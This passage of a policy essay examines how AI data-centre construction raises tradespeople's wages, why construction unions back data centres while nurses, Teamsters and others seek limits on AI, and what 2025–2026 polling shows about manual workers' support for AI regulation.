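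Fortune (2025) reports that some projects that would usually take a couple of years now take as little as six months. Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, told Osmonbekov that developers also pay for workers' travel, meals and housing. The contractor DPR Construction offers living allowances and bonuses to people who will move to a site, according to HR Dive. Hourly wage figures leave out these gains in bargaining power, though part of the money only compensates people for living away from home.

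House builders cannot do the same, because few buyers would pay much more to move in a month sooner. So builders wait for crews, finish fewer homes or charge more. Across nine trades, an average of 47% of builders reported shortages in September 2026, up from 42% in April 2025, according to an NAHB survey that Osmonbekov cites. If weak demand were the only problem, shortages should have eased as builders cut jobs. Contractors on other large projects also face higher costs. *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) cites a Georgia survey that links data centres to stiffer competition for skilled workers and to effects on other developments. It also cites Oxford Economics, which reports that building costs rose more than 7% in a year in Dallas, Pittsburgh and Baltimore, against 3.9% nationally.

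But mortgage rates hurt home buyers more than data centres do. NAHB's *HBI Report Reveals Economic Impact of Labor Shortages on Housing Production* (2025) estimates that the whole shortage of skilled labour, whatever its cause, costs home building $10.8 billion a year and keeps 19,000 houses from being built. That is about 1.4% of the 1.36 million homes that builders started in 2025. Shortages were also much worse before the AI boom, reaching a record 76% among single-family builders in October 2021 (NAHB 2021). Simonson likewise attributes the housing slump mostly to mortgage rates and to house prices that are high relative to incomes.

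### Immigration, retirement and the power grid

Immigration enforcement is the most obvious rival explanation for the shortage of building workers. NAHB (2026) reports that raids are keeping even legal workers away from sites. The New York Fed's *Assessing the Current State of Wage Inflation* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) lists both data centres and lower immigration as possible reasons why trend wage growth specific to construction and mining has risen since 2022.

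KPMG's figures cover electricians, plumbers and cooling specialists, but immigration enforcement mostly removes workers from other trades. Immigrants hold 51% to 57% of jobs in drywall, plastering, roofing, painting and flooring, according to Peck (2026), in *Homebuilders say they struggle to find workers amid ICE crackdowns*.

Earlier immigration enforcement did little to raise the pay of the workers who stayed. Between 2008 and 2013, the federal government extended a programme called Secure Communities county by county, using fingerprints from local arrests to find people it could deport. KPMG found that new homes of the same quality rose 12% to 17% in price within three years in the affected counties, while construction wages did not rise. Howard, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Cracking Down, Pricing Up*, found that relative wages rose slowly under the same programme, to 4.6% above the baseline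 by the third year. That is about 1.5% a year, half the lead that KPMG measured for tradespeople in the data centre states.

Howard explains why in the University of Utah's *What mass deportation means for housing costs*. Framers complement plumbers and electricians because someone has to frame a house before the other trades can finish it. When there are fewer framers, builders start fewer houses and need fewer electricians. The programme began during a housing slump, when builders had little reason to bid for replacements, so wages might respond more in a stronger market. But if the same thing is happening now, enforcement helps explain why residential electricians' pay is lagging, and makes it harder to explain why other electricians' pay is rising.

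Retirement is too gradual to explain a gap that has widened in two years. The median construction worker was 42 in 2023, only a year older than the median American worker, according to Eye on Housing, NAHB's economics blog. Retirements should also affect house builders and data centre contractors similarly.

Power-grid work is harder to separate from data centres because it uses the same people. PwC's *The real risk to the AI economy* lists utilities, chip factories and projects under two federal spending laws as competitors for skilled workers. KPMG's method would credit data centres with any pay rises that these projects caused in the same 12 states. Some grid work exists only because data centres need power, but utilities also have old lines to replace, and that work would continue after an AI slump.

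### What happens when the building slows

A data centre of 250,000 square feet takes about 1,500 skilled tradespeople to build, according to PwC. Bahar and Wright estimate that data centres leave a typical county with only 100 to 200 more jobs, and many of those are in data processing and telecommunications. A few electricians and cooling technicians stay on after construction, and the other tradespeople have to find work on another site.

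Companies plan to keep building data centres for years. The consultancy McKinsey projects that data centres worldwide will need $6.7 trillion of investment through 2030 (Fore, 2026, *Google data center lead says 'hundreds of thousands' of skilled trade jobs*). Most of the AI share of that money will buy chips and other computing equipment rather than buildings. Peter Hanbury, a partner at the consultancy Bain, says four things must go right to justify the investment (Obando, 2026, *A $6 trillion question hangs over the AI construction boom*). More than 100 American communities have passed moratoriums on data centres, according to Brookings.

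Trades pay could stop rising faster than other pay well before data-centre construction stops. Contractors' need for electricians depends on how much they build each year, so if companies build as much in 2028 as in 2027, they need no extra workers, even though they keep adding computing capacity. Pay would be affected more if construction stopped entirely. CSIS's 63,000 to 140,000 extra tradespeople equal 2% to 5% of the staff of non-residential trade contractors. At the elasticity of demand of 1.34 that Liu and colleagues use, losing that much work would lower pay at those firms by about 1.5% to 3.5% if nobody left the trades, though electricians near the largest sites would lose far more.

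Earlier booms ended badly for many of the people who worked on them, and a bust can also leave tradespeople scarce years later. William Carrington's 1996 study of the Trans-Alaska pipeline found that Alaskan pay rose sharply during construction, from 1974 to 1977, and fell back afterwards. The American construction industry lost more than a million craft workers between the peak of the housing boom, around 2005, and 2022, according to the Home Builders Institute, and tradespeople's share of its workforce fell from 71% to under 61%. Many never came back, which is probably one reason builders were so short of workers in 2021.

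Union leaders in Kansas City answer that all construction is temporary, and that members' careers depend on a steady run of projects. That is fair as long as other projects follow. The present boom is much smaller than the housing boom, and an electrician who leaves a data centre could work on the grid, in factories or, if mortgage rates fall, on houses.

Apprentices are taking a bigger risk, because electricians who start training in 2026 will qualify around 2030, the last year in McKinsey's projection. Unions report record enrolment in their training programmes, according to Construction Owners' *AI data center boom raises job concerns*.

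## How manual workers' unions have divided over AI rules

The unions that train those apprentices now lobby for data centres in statehouses and at town hearings. Other manual workers' unions want to keep driverless lorries off the roads or stop software from sacking people. Bomey (2026), in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off*, quotes Arthur Wheaton, a labour specialist at Cornell University, on why they disagree: "One loses, the other might gain." Broadly, unions whose members build things for the AI industry want it to grow, while unions whose members could lose work to AI want limits on how employers use it.

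### The construction unions' alliance with OpenAI

On 28 September 2026, five construction unions joined OpenAI, the investment firm Blackstone, Blackstone's data-centre company QTS and the Japanese investor SoftBank in a campaign group called the American Infrastructure Alliance. The unions represent electricians, plumbers and pipefitters, sheet-metal workers, insulators and ironworkers. According to *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols, 2026), the group will start in seven states, including Texas, Georgia, Ohio and Pennsylvania. It offers to help officials write standards for data centres in 2027 and hopes they will avoid moratoriums on new ones in return.

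The threat to data centre construction is real. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) recounts that New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium in July 2026. Weeks later, it adds, the governor of Texas, who had long courted the industry, paused new grid connections until the state completed an audit. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed halting all new data centres until AI safeguards are in place.

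In exchange for their support, the unions want the work to go to their members. LIUNA (2026), the labourers' union, also opposes moratoriums and asks states to require a project labor agreement at each site, which is a contract signed before building starts that sets pay and conditions for everyone on the project. The union wants local hiring, registered apprenticeships, less use of water and protection for households' electricity bills as well.

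Technology companies have agreed to some of this voluntarily. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions, the umbrella body for construction unions, to support union jobs and expand apprenticeships, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). Meta signed an agreement with the same body to recruit directly from union training centres, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta partners with trade unions to build AI data centers*.

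Construction unions oppose rules that stop data centres from being built, but favour rules that reserve the construction work for well-paid labour. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, wrote his proposed standards for data centres with union leaders. Developers would have to submit training plans, create at least 200 construction jobs and pay the prevailing wage, which is the usual local rate for each trade. A Michigan bill described by MultiState would deny data centres special electricity rates unless they met similar conditions.

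Such rules can increase union members' bargaining power even if the number of jobs stays the same. Only about 11% of American construction workers belong to a union. If every contractor must pay union-level wages, non-union firms can no longer win the work by paying less.

### Bills that unions stopped or changed

State legislators introduced more than 300 bills to restrain data centres in the first five months of 2026 and proposed bans in 11 states, according to *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026). Union opposition helped defeat bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania.

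In Colorado, Senator Cathy Kipp proposed clean-energy requirements and other restrictions, then added tax breaks to win over labour groups, but they still opposed the bill. They argued that developers would build in Wyoming instead, where the power might come from fossil fuels. Kipp withdrew the bill days before the session ended in May.

Unions in Maine supported a bill to study possible restrictions, but stopped supporting it when lawmakers added a temporary ban. The governor then vetoed the bill. Jason Shedlock, who leads the state's construction unions, was especially troubled that some lawmakers dismissed building work as temporary. His complaint has some merit, because almost every building project would fail a test that counted only permanent jobs.

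Construction unions have also threatened to withhold campaign support from politicians who oppose data centres, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in Business Report's *Data centers face backlash, but unions are fighting for the jobs*. But the moratorium in New York and the pause in Texas show that governors will sometimes act against the unions.

### Why the construction unions want data centres

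Some union branches depend heavily on building data centres, which accounted for only 2.3% of American construction spending in the spring of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Union officials told Construction Owners that data centres provide 40% to 50% of members' working hours in some markets. A moratorium on building them could leave half of a local branch looking for work, even though it would hardly change national employment.

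Electricians have the largest stake. *Essential to the Future of AI* (2026), published by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers (IBEW), puts electrical subcontractors' share of a typical data centre's construction costs at 45% to 70%. That includes equipment, so wages are a smaller share. IBEW members also make some of the equipment, including transformers and batteries, and others work for the utilities that supply the power.

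The plumbers' union gave its branches a lobbying guide in July 2026 (United Association, 2026). It describes Local 602, in the Washington area, where apprenticeship enrolment rose by roughly half in four years, to over 1,360. The local's membership grew by about a third, to more than 6,500, and the extra hours paid for better pensions and medical benefits. The union also argues that the work continues after construction, because operators need maintenance and replace cooling and electrical systems every 10 to 15 years.

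Some of the guide's other claims are weak. It estimates that planned data centres could need between 280,000 and 850,000 of the union's members if developers built them all at once. The upper figure is about twice the union's whole membership, and even the lower one is twice CSIS's highest estimate of the extra tradespeople AI data centres will need in all trades combined. The guide attributes opposition to "small groups of vocal residents", although polls in 2026 found that most Americans opposed a data centre nearby.

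The guide also tells members that data centres "are not going away". If that were true of the whole country, a moratorium could not cost the country many jobs. The argument works better for a single county, because if it refuses a data centre, the jobs go elsewhere, and a plumber with a family may not want to follow them.

Finally, the guide asks readers to imagine the same data centres in China. Fortune (2026) reports that unions have joined technology companies in presenting AI as a national-security race. Opponents of slowing AI development use the same argument, so a union that repeats it to defend a building site may also help defeat rules that would not affect the site.

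### Critics within the labour movement

Some manual workers' unions support a moratorium on data centres. National Nurses United, whose members provide hands-on care, has endorsed the one proposed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez. Jamie Brown, its co-president, said in April 2026 that hospital managers were using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing levels, override nurses' judgement and watch staff. Nurses gain no work from data centres, and the moratorium would give legislators a reason to pass the safeguards the union wants.

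The AAUP, the professors' association, also backs the moratorium, but the larger teachers' union it is affiliated with does not. That union's president, Randi Weingarten, stood beside Sanders when he called for the moratorium but said that her union wanted protections and would defer to the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Of the about half a dozen union leaders at that event, only those of the nurses' and flight attendants' unions explicitly supported slowing construction.

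A resolution at the August 2026 convention of AFSCME, a public employees' union whose members include water and road workers, warned that data centres would put pressure on water utilities and the towns that run them (*Data Centers*, AFSCME). A data centre may bring these members extra work, but their employers could have to pay for new pipes and treatment plants.

Stephen Lerner, an organiser who helped to create the cleaners' campaign Justice for Janitors, wants the whole labour movement to join the opposition to data centres. In Portside's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), he argues that unions must choose now which side they are on. Some electricians agree with him and think data-centre work is "for sellouts", according to the title of an article reposted by the University of Georgia.

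Other critics think construction unions should keep building but ask for more. Jacobin argues that public hostility to AI puts these unions in a good position to make demands about safety, job protection and profit-sharing. The Real News Network carries a similar argument about workers at choke points in the data-centre supply chain, where a stoppage would delay everything else.

The economics support part of this argument. Because delay is so expensive for developers, a union that controls the supply of electricians could win much more than wages. But protecting call-centre workers would mean using its members' bargaining power for other people's benefit. If the union pushed too hard, developers could turn to non-union contractors.

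*Should Blue-Collar Workers Care About AI Taking White-Collar Jobs?* (Arnet, 2026) treats its title question as an ethical one. Tradespeople also have a selfish reason to care, since displaced office workers could eventually compete with them. But when a data centre is cancelled, tradespeople lose work immediately.

### The Teamsters and driverless vehicles

The Teamsters represent lorry drivers, delivery drivers and warehouse workers. Their president, Sean O'Brien, leads a campaign to keep driverless taxis and lorries off public roads unless they carry a human "safety operator". The union also belongs to the umbrella body for construction unions, because some of its members drive concrete mixers and deliver materials to building sites. It can therefore gain from the construction of data centres while opposing one of the technologies that run on them.

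The main test has been in California, where the legislature passed AB 316 in 2023. The bill would have required a trained person in every driverless vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, saying regulators already had enough authority, and vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024. In 2025 the Teamsters supported a state bill in Massachusetts and a proposed ordinance in Boston that would also require a human operator.

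In 2024 Kentucky's legislature passed a compromise law over the governor's veto and the Teamsters' objections. It legalised driverless vehicles but required a licensed driver in lorries heavier than 62,000 pounds until the end of July 2026, which gave drivers of the heaviest lorries about two years of protection.

Permanently requiring a human operator in the cab would remove most of the financial reason to automate. Drivers' wages and benefits made up about 44% of the cost of running a lorry in 2024, according to the American Transportation Research Institute. A company that must still pay an operator saves none of that unless the operator earns less than a driver. It would probably also have to stop the lorry whenever the operator needed to rest.

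But the rule would protect the number of jobs better than pay. If software did the driving, employers could argue that the operator needed less skill, and more people would be able to do the job. The Teamsters would still need a contract that paid operators as drivers.

The union argues for the rule on grounds of jobs and safety. Peter Finn, a Teamsters vice-president, told Bomey that robotaxis exist to "get rid of the driver" and that communities can decide how to use the technology. Chris Urmson, chief executive of the driverless-lorry company Aurora, answers that trucking is dangerous work and the campaign is misguided.

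The safety evidence on robotaxis favours the companies. Waymo's researchers reported in 2025 that, over 56.7 million miles without a driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas. Waymo has an interest in the result, and driverless lorries on motorways have a much shorter record. The jobs argument does not depend on who drives better, so it would hold even if driverless lorries proved as safe as Waymo's cars.

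The same division can exist inside one union. SMART, which joined the alliance with OpenAI, represents both railway crews and the sheet-metal workers who make cooling ducts. Its railway members have campaigned for years for rules that keep two people on each freight train.

### Car workers and the use of new machines

The United Auto Workers (UAW) objects to how employers use machines, not to the machines themselves. Its president, Shawn Fain, has criticised the "corporate narrative" that companies should use technology to cut jobs and increase profits, saying that "it doesn't have to be that way".

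One alternative is shorter hours. During its 2023 strike against the three big Detroit carmakers, the UAW asked for a 32-hour week at 40 hours' pay but did not win it. If new machines raise each worker's hourly output by 25%, a plant can make the same number of cars in 32 hours with the same staff, but the company would save nothing on labour. A rival that instead cut a fifth of its workforce could undercut it, so the union would need either an industry-wide contract or a law.

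Fain's statement sets out an aim but, unlike the Teamsters' proposal, does not specify a legal requirement. Even Hyundai's Korean union won only talks about how robots affect jobs.

### The federation's rules for AI at work

The AFL-CIO has to represent both electricians and nurses, so it concentrates on demands the two groups can accept. Its June 2026 convention called for data centres to use union labour and for technology companies to pay their share of energy and water costs. It did not call for a moratorium. Sara Nelson, president of the flight attendants' union, told Bloomberg Law that the resolution fell short.

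The AFL-CIO is more ambitious about workplace rules. Its convention called for mandatory bargaining over technological change, limits on surveillance and protection for workers AI might replace, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*.

California has adopted some of this agenda. On 30 September 2026 Newsom signed four laws on AI at work, which Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes:

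- SB 947 forbids employers to rely solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the decision against other relevant information.
- SB 951 applies to large layoffs, relocations and closures for which employers must already give notice. If automation is wholly or substantially the cause, the notice must include information about it.
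- AB 1883 restricts surveillance that infers workers' emotions or collects data from their nervous systems.
- AB 1331 generally bans surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) reports that it sponsored all four measures and that the Teamsters co-sponsored all but the law on layoff notices. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties.

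Newsom had vetoed a predecessor of SB 947 in 2025. That bill would also have required employers to tell workers in advance that they used automated decision systems. According to HR Dive, he objected that the bill might deprive employers of "a potentially valuable tool for rewarding high-performing employees".

These laws strengthen workers' position only modestly. SB 947 makes dismissal slower and easier to challenge, so closely monitored workers face less threat of being fired, but an employer can still track a warehouse worker's every movement and use the data to set the pace. SB 951 does not prevent any layoffs, but it directs a state agency to study AI's effects on hiring. That study could be valuable because it might show whether displaced office workers are moving into manual jobs.

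### Rules for riders and drivers in Europe

European unions have won stricter limits on automated management in one kind of manual work. The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which the European Trade Union Confederation campaigned for, covers people who get work through apps, such as delivery riders and taxi drivers. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, whereas California's law lets employers rely mainly on software as long as a person corroborates the result. It also bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

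Britain's union federation, the TUC, has asked for similar rules in all jobs. In April 2024 it published a draft law that would require employers to consult staff before using AI for high-risk decisions, give workers a right to human review and ban harmful uses of emotion recognition. Like the AFL-CIO, the TUC represents both manual and office workers, and these rules would help both without threatening anyone's construction work.

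### Safety rules for the most capable models

The table sorts the unions' main demands by the kind of oversight they involve.

| Demand | Main supporters | Kind of oversight | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No moratoriums | Construction unions | Data centres, against limits | Governor vetoed a ban in Maine, but New York imposed one |
| Good wages and training on site | Construction unions, AFL-CIO | Data centres, with conditions | Twelve states besides New Jersey attach wage or labour conditions to tax breaks |
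| National moratorium until safeguards exist | Nurses | Data centres, for limits | Proposed in Congress |
| Human operator in driverless vehicles | Teamsters | AI at work | Vetoed twice in California |
| Human check on automated dismissals | AFL-CIO, Teamsters | AI at work | Signed in California |
| No use of technology to cut jobs | UAW | AI at work | Remains a bargaining aim |

These demands do not include safety rules for the most capable models, such as those in SB 53, which California passed in September 2025. The law requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The California Governor's Office (2025) presented it as a way to understand and reduce risk while supporting innovation.

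Unions' vocabulary can hide the gap. The AFL-CIO's convention called for "worker-centered AI safety guardrails" in a resolution on workplace safety, alongside protections against heat illness and asbestos. The AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI* uses "AI Safety Guardrails" to mean protection for jobs, rights and freedoms. A legislator would be wrong to read either as an endorsement of testing for dangerous capabilities.

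Nurses come closest to asking for rules on developers. National Nurses United (2026) promoted AB 2575, a 2026 California bill that aimed to stop developers and hospitals from avoiding responsibility by blaming the health worker who used an AI tool. The bill would make medical products safer, but it has little to do with whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

Unions that have not demanded safety rules for advanced AI models do not necessarily oppose them, and the labor and AI safety movements have some links. The AFL-CIO and several of its affiliates signed a statement on AI that the Economic Policy Institute published with the Future of Life Institute and Encode AI, two groups that campaign for such rules. In 2024 the performers' union SAG-AFTRA urged Newsom to sign SB 1047, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, but he vetoed the bill.

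Most AI safety rules would hardly affect construction unions, so the unions have little reason to resist them, even though OpenAI is now both their ally and a source of their work. Testing a model and reporting incidents cost very little compared with building a data centre, and developers went on building after SB 53 passed. A limit on how much computing power companies may use to train models would cause conflict, because it would reduce the need for new data centres. An electrician could lose as much work from such a limit as from a moratorium on building them, even if nobody had intended the limit to affect construction.

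## Whether gains for manual workers would weaken support for AI oversight

Gains for manual workers could weaken support for caps on computing power without weakening support for testing new AI models. An electrician who would lose work under a cap may still want the government to test new models.

Surveys up to late 2026 suggest that gains for manual workers would have little effect on public support for AI safety rules. The gains would matter most in fights over data centres, where a small number of well-organised workers have a lot at stake. But few manual workers have gained much from AI so far, so no survey can yet show how their views change once they have.

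### Self-interest, wider concern and leverage

People might support whatever protects their income. If so, tradespeople whose pay rises because of AI will stop backing limits on it, and graduates whose pay falls will start to demand them. Something similar happened with computers in Britain. *We Were the Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019) cites research by Aina Gallego and colleagues in which educated workers in industries that relied on computers became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour.

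But one worker can have several financial interests in AI. Suppose a data centre raises an electrician's pay by 3%, or $1,800 a year on a salary of $60,000, and adds $15 a month to every household's electricity bill. The electrician would be $1,620 a year better off, and a cleaner in the same town $180 worse off. An electrician who gains because AI makes office work cheap also has conflicting interests in better AI models. They would raise demand for her work now, but they might one day control a robot that can wire a house.

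Other people judge AI mainly by its effects on the country, such as whether it is safe, whether it puts others out of work, and whether a few companies keep the gains. Political scientists call this sociotropic concern. A pay rise of their own wouldn't resolve these concerns, so it should change their views very little. Rising unemployment or a serious accident should change their views much more.

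The leverage argument is about whether governments and companies have to listen to workers, whatever those workers want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have influence beyond their votes because governments need them to pay taxes, run public services and fight wars, and companies need them as workers and customers. Officials and managers can't neglect for long the people they depend on. The paper argues that AI could remove this dependence as governments and companies replace people one task at a time, without anyone planning to take power from the public. Elections might continue, but a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

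Applied to manual work, the argument implies that plumbers and lorry drivers will keep their influence longer than office workers, because employers will need them for longer. A shortage of manual workers would give them an unusually good chance to demand rules on AI, though they might use their influence for something else, as the construction unions have done by defending data centres. They would lose that chance if robots learned to do their work.

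Pensioners are a partial counterexample, because they vote in large numbers and have kept generous benefits in many rich countries even though employers don't need their labour. But workers' taxes pay for those benefits, so these governments still depend on workers. Kulveit and colleagues are worried about governments that no longer need workers.

### What Americans told pollsters in 2026

Most Americans want more control over AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a late-September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In it, 64% said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Democrats (76%) were more likely than Republicans (54%) to say it was developing too fast.

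The same poll suggests that people see protecting workers and controlling AI as compatible. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said so about protecting workers. If 80% of people hold each view, at least 60% must hold both. Only about half gave the same priority to promoting innovation. One respondent, a lorry driver in Minnesota, said his main concern about AI was job losses, including his own.

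Other polls found similar support for regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that two-thirds of Americans want more regulation of AI and 12% want less. The share wanting more had risen six points since December 2025. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a poll for Harvard's Center for American Political Studies wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. Some of the recent rise may reflect news from September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about losing control of AI and the heads of several AI companies called for stronger safeguards.

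Navigator Research also found that even AI's heaviest users want more regulation. These users benefit from AI and could lose out if strict rules slowed it down, so their view counts against the narrow claim that people who gain from AI will oppose regulating it.

The published summaries of these polls don't split the answers by education, occupation or income, so they can't show whether manual workers differ from office workers. Party is a poor substitute, because voters also take their opinions on AI from their party's leaders. The best American comparison by education is from 2018, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 people and found that 57% of college graduates supported developing AI, against 29% of people with no more than a high-school education. If that gap has lasted, the people most likely to do manual work are more wary of AI than graduates are, and a pay rise would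 have to overcome that wariness to weaken their support for oversight.

Most Americans would still support more AI regulation even if many manual workers stopped supporting it. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, and the 14.4 million people who work in construction, maintenance and natural resources make up about 5% of them. If their support for more regulation fell from two-thirds to one-third, national support would fall from 66% to about 64%. The same drop among all 61 million people in the broad manual groups would reduce national support to about 59%.

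Manual workers' opposition would have more influence through their unions. Construction unions helped defeat data-centre bills in Illinois and Pennsylvania in a year when seven in ten Americans opposed a data centre in their area, according to a Gallup poll.

### Manual workers and professionals compared

The best recent survey to include occupation, reported by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, covered 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

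Manual workers and professionals gave almost identical answers. After adjusting for education, income, age and views of AI, both groups scored about 0.08 points below people who were not in the labour force, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, support rose with education, with the most educated group scoring about two-thirds of a point higher than the least educated.

Graduates' stronger support for AI regulation is more likely to come from having heard more about AI than from wanting to protect their jobs. People who knew more about AI also supported regulation more. AI threatens office work most, so if graduates were protecting their jobs, professionals and managers should have been keener on regulation than manual workers with the same education, and they weren't.

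Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment on what kind of regulation people want. Each person chose between pairs of proposals that varied at random in whether they aimed at people's safety or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Proposals aimed at safety were 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those aimed at innovation.

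The 1,632 "elite" respondents had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job. Their preference for safety over innovation was 8.5 points weaker than that of the 6,446 respondents who had none of these. So people lower down the social scale are slightly less likely to say that AI needs regulating, but they care more about safety when they have to choose between safety and innovation.

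This result is less secure than the others because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. The non-elite group also included pensioners, unemployed people and clerks. Safety in the experiment meant protection from AI at work, in policing and in war, rather than testing whether a new model could help someone build a weapon.

People had no clear preference for whether governments or technology firms should set the rules for AI at work, although they preferred governments to set them for policing and war. That makes it easier for companies to argue that they should set their own workplace rules.

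The survey gives some evidence that self-interest affects people's views on AI safety. People who expected AI to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly than people who expected to benefit. But people who saw AI as a risk to society also preferred safety more strongly, and many people probably held both views. In December 2025, manual workers had little reason to think AI was raising their pay, so similar opinions among plumbers and lawyers at that point don't rule out a split if plumbers later gain a lot.

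### How job losses and profits change opinions

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports a survey of 24,493 people in 11 rich countries: Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Norway, Poland, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. In every country a majority wanted an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, ranging from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

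The survey also measured how strictly people wanted governments to regulate AI at work in scenarios where it had different effects on jobs and profits. Demand for strict rules was highest when AI eliminated jobs and brought firms no extra profit. It fell sharply when AI also created new jobs. People on the left wanted stricter rules than people on the right, but the scenarios affected opinions across the political spectrum and had a larger effect than ideology.

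Surprisingly, people did not want the strictest rules when layoffs raised profits. We would expect them to if they mainly resented companies getting rich by sacking workers. They seem to have judged the layoffs by whether they achieved anything. Job losses that benefit no one look like pure waste, whereas a profitable firm can at least expand, pay taxes or cut its prices.

The result on new jobs suggests another way that gains in manual work could weaken support for oversight. If AI destroyed office jobs but created jobs for electricians, even people who would never become electricians might accept looser rules because the economy seemed to be holding up. Construction unions make this kind of argument when they tell legislators how many jobs a data centre will bring. But the scenarios involved new jobs rather than higher pay, so a pay rise caused by a shortage of workers might not reassure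 anyone.

Sacchi and Buzzelli date the survey to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–25 in another. Either way, most respondents answered before AI agents could do much office work, and before the safety debate of September 2026. Opinions about an imagined job loss may also differ from opinions about a real one. In an American experiment, reading news about technology changing jobs, sometimes jobs like the reader's own, had only modest effects on support for regulation.

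More recent evidence suggests that people worry more about their industry than about their own job. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in the United Kingdom, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. People who thought AI was likely to replace their own job were slightly more positive about AI's effect on politics than other people were, and many of them expected AI to be good for jobs in their industry. Workers who expected severe harm to jobs in their industry were much more negative about AI's effect on politics, at 0.84 to 0.98 standard deviations below average.

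This is some evidence of wider concern, but it is imperfect. Many of the other jobs that keep up a worker's pay are in her own industry, so she may fear for the whole industry out of self-interest. Jacobs also warns that his results are only associations. A person who is gloomy about AI in general will probably give gloomy answers to both questions.

His survey also suggests that higher pay wouldn't settle every complaint manual workers have about AI. Only 26% of the workers he classified valued their job mainly for the money. The rest mostly cared about its purpose, the people they worked with or the status it gave them, and the proportions were similar among manual and office workers. When he asked how large a guaranteed income would persuade them to quit, 17% of blue-collar workers and 21% of white-collar workers turned down even 120% of their pay. A welder who takes pride in his skill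 might object to cameras that track his every movement even if his wage had doubled.

### Data centres and electricity bills

Opinion on data centres is easier to explain by self-interest, which gives most manual workers reason to oppose them. *The betrayal behind the data-center backlash* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which the share of Americans who think data centres raise electricity bills grew from 43% in January 2026 to nearly 60% in July. Only 16% thought data centres benefited both their area and the country.

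Very few manual workers build data centres. Most cleaners, cooks and warehouse workers would pay any increase in electricity prices but get none of the construction wages. A longer boom would give electricians more reason to oppose limits, but it would not give other manual workers a reason to join them.

Even without a rise in manual workers' pay, opposition might fade if developers paid for their own electricity, as the AFL-CIO has asked. It would also fade, still without a rise in their pay, if people came to think that AI was making the country richer.

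### What earlier robots did to voting

The best evidence on how workers respond politically to automation comes from industrial robots, and so far workers have responded by shifting to nationalist parties. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015.

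People's current jobs are a misleading measure of their exposure to robots. If a robot replaces a car worker and he becomes a restaurant cleaner, his new job makes him look safe from automation even though he has already been displaced by it. The study therefore used each person's age, sex, education and region to estimate which jobs they would probably have had in the early 1990s, before robots spread. It combined this with estimates of how easily machines could do each job, then multiplied the result by how fast the person's country was adopting robots.

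People at the 75th percentile of exposure to robots were 3.5 percentage points more likely to vote for a radical-right party than people at the 25th. That is a large effect, because these parties averaged only about 5% of the vote in the sample, according to Bocconi University, where the researchers work. The gap reached 6.5 points in places where robots affected some people much more than others, such as northern France in 2002.

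The result held when the researchers adjusted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and fear of losing status. But the measure uses age, sex and education, so any other trend that pushed the same people to the right faster in countries with more robots would look like an effect of robots.

Anelli and colleagues found in 2019 that left-wing parties did not gain support from workers losing out to robots, even though these parties usually promise more redistribution. They also found some sign of losses for mainstream left parties. They suggest several reasons. Governments short of money couldn't credibly promise to compensate workers who lost out, and centre-left and centre-right parties had become more alike. Robots had also weakened trade unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left. Radical-right parties offered to protect workers and take back control from distant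 economic forces.

People may also blame others for losses that automation causes. Anelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants chose which workers to lay off. They picked more immigrants when the company was introducing automation than when it was merely restructuring. If AI had the same effect, workers who lost pay might demand limits on immigration or trade rather than on AI.

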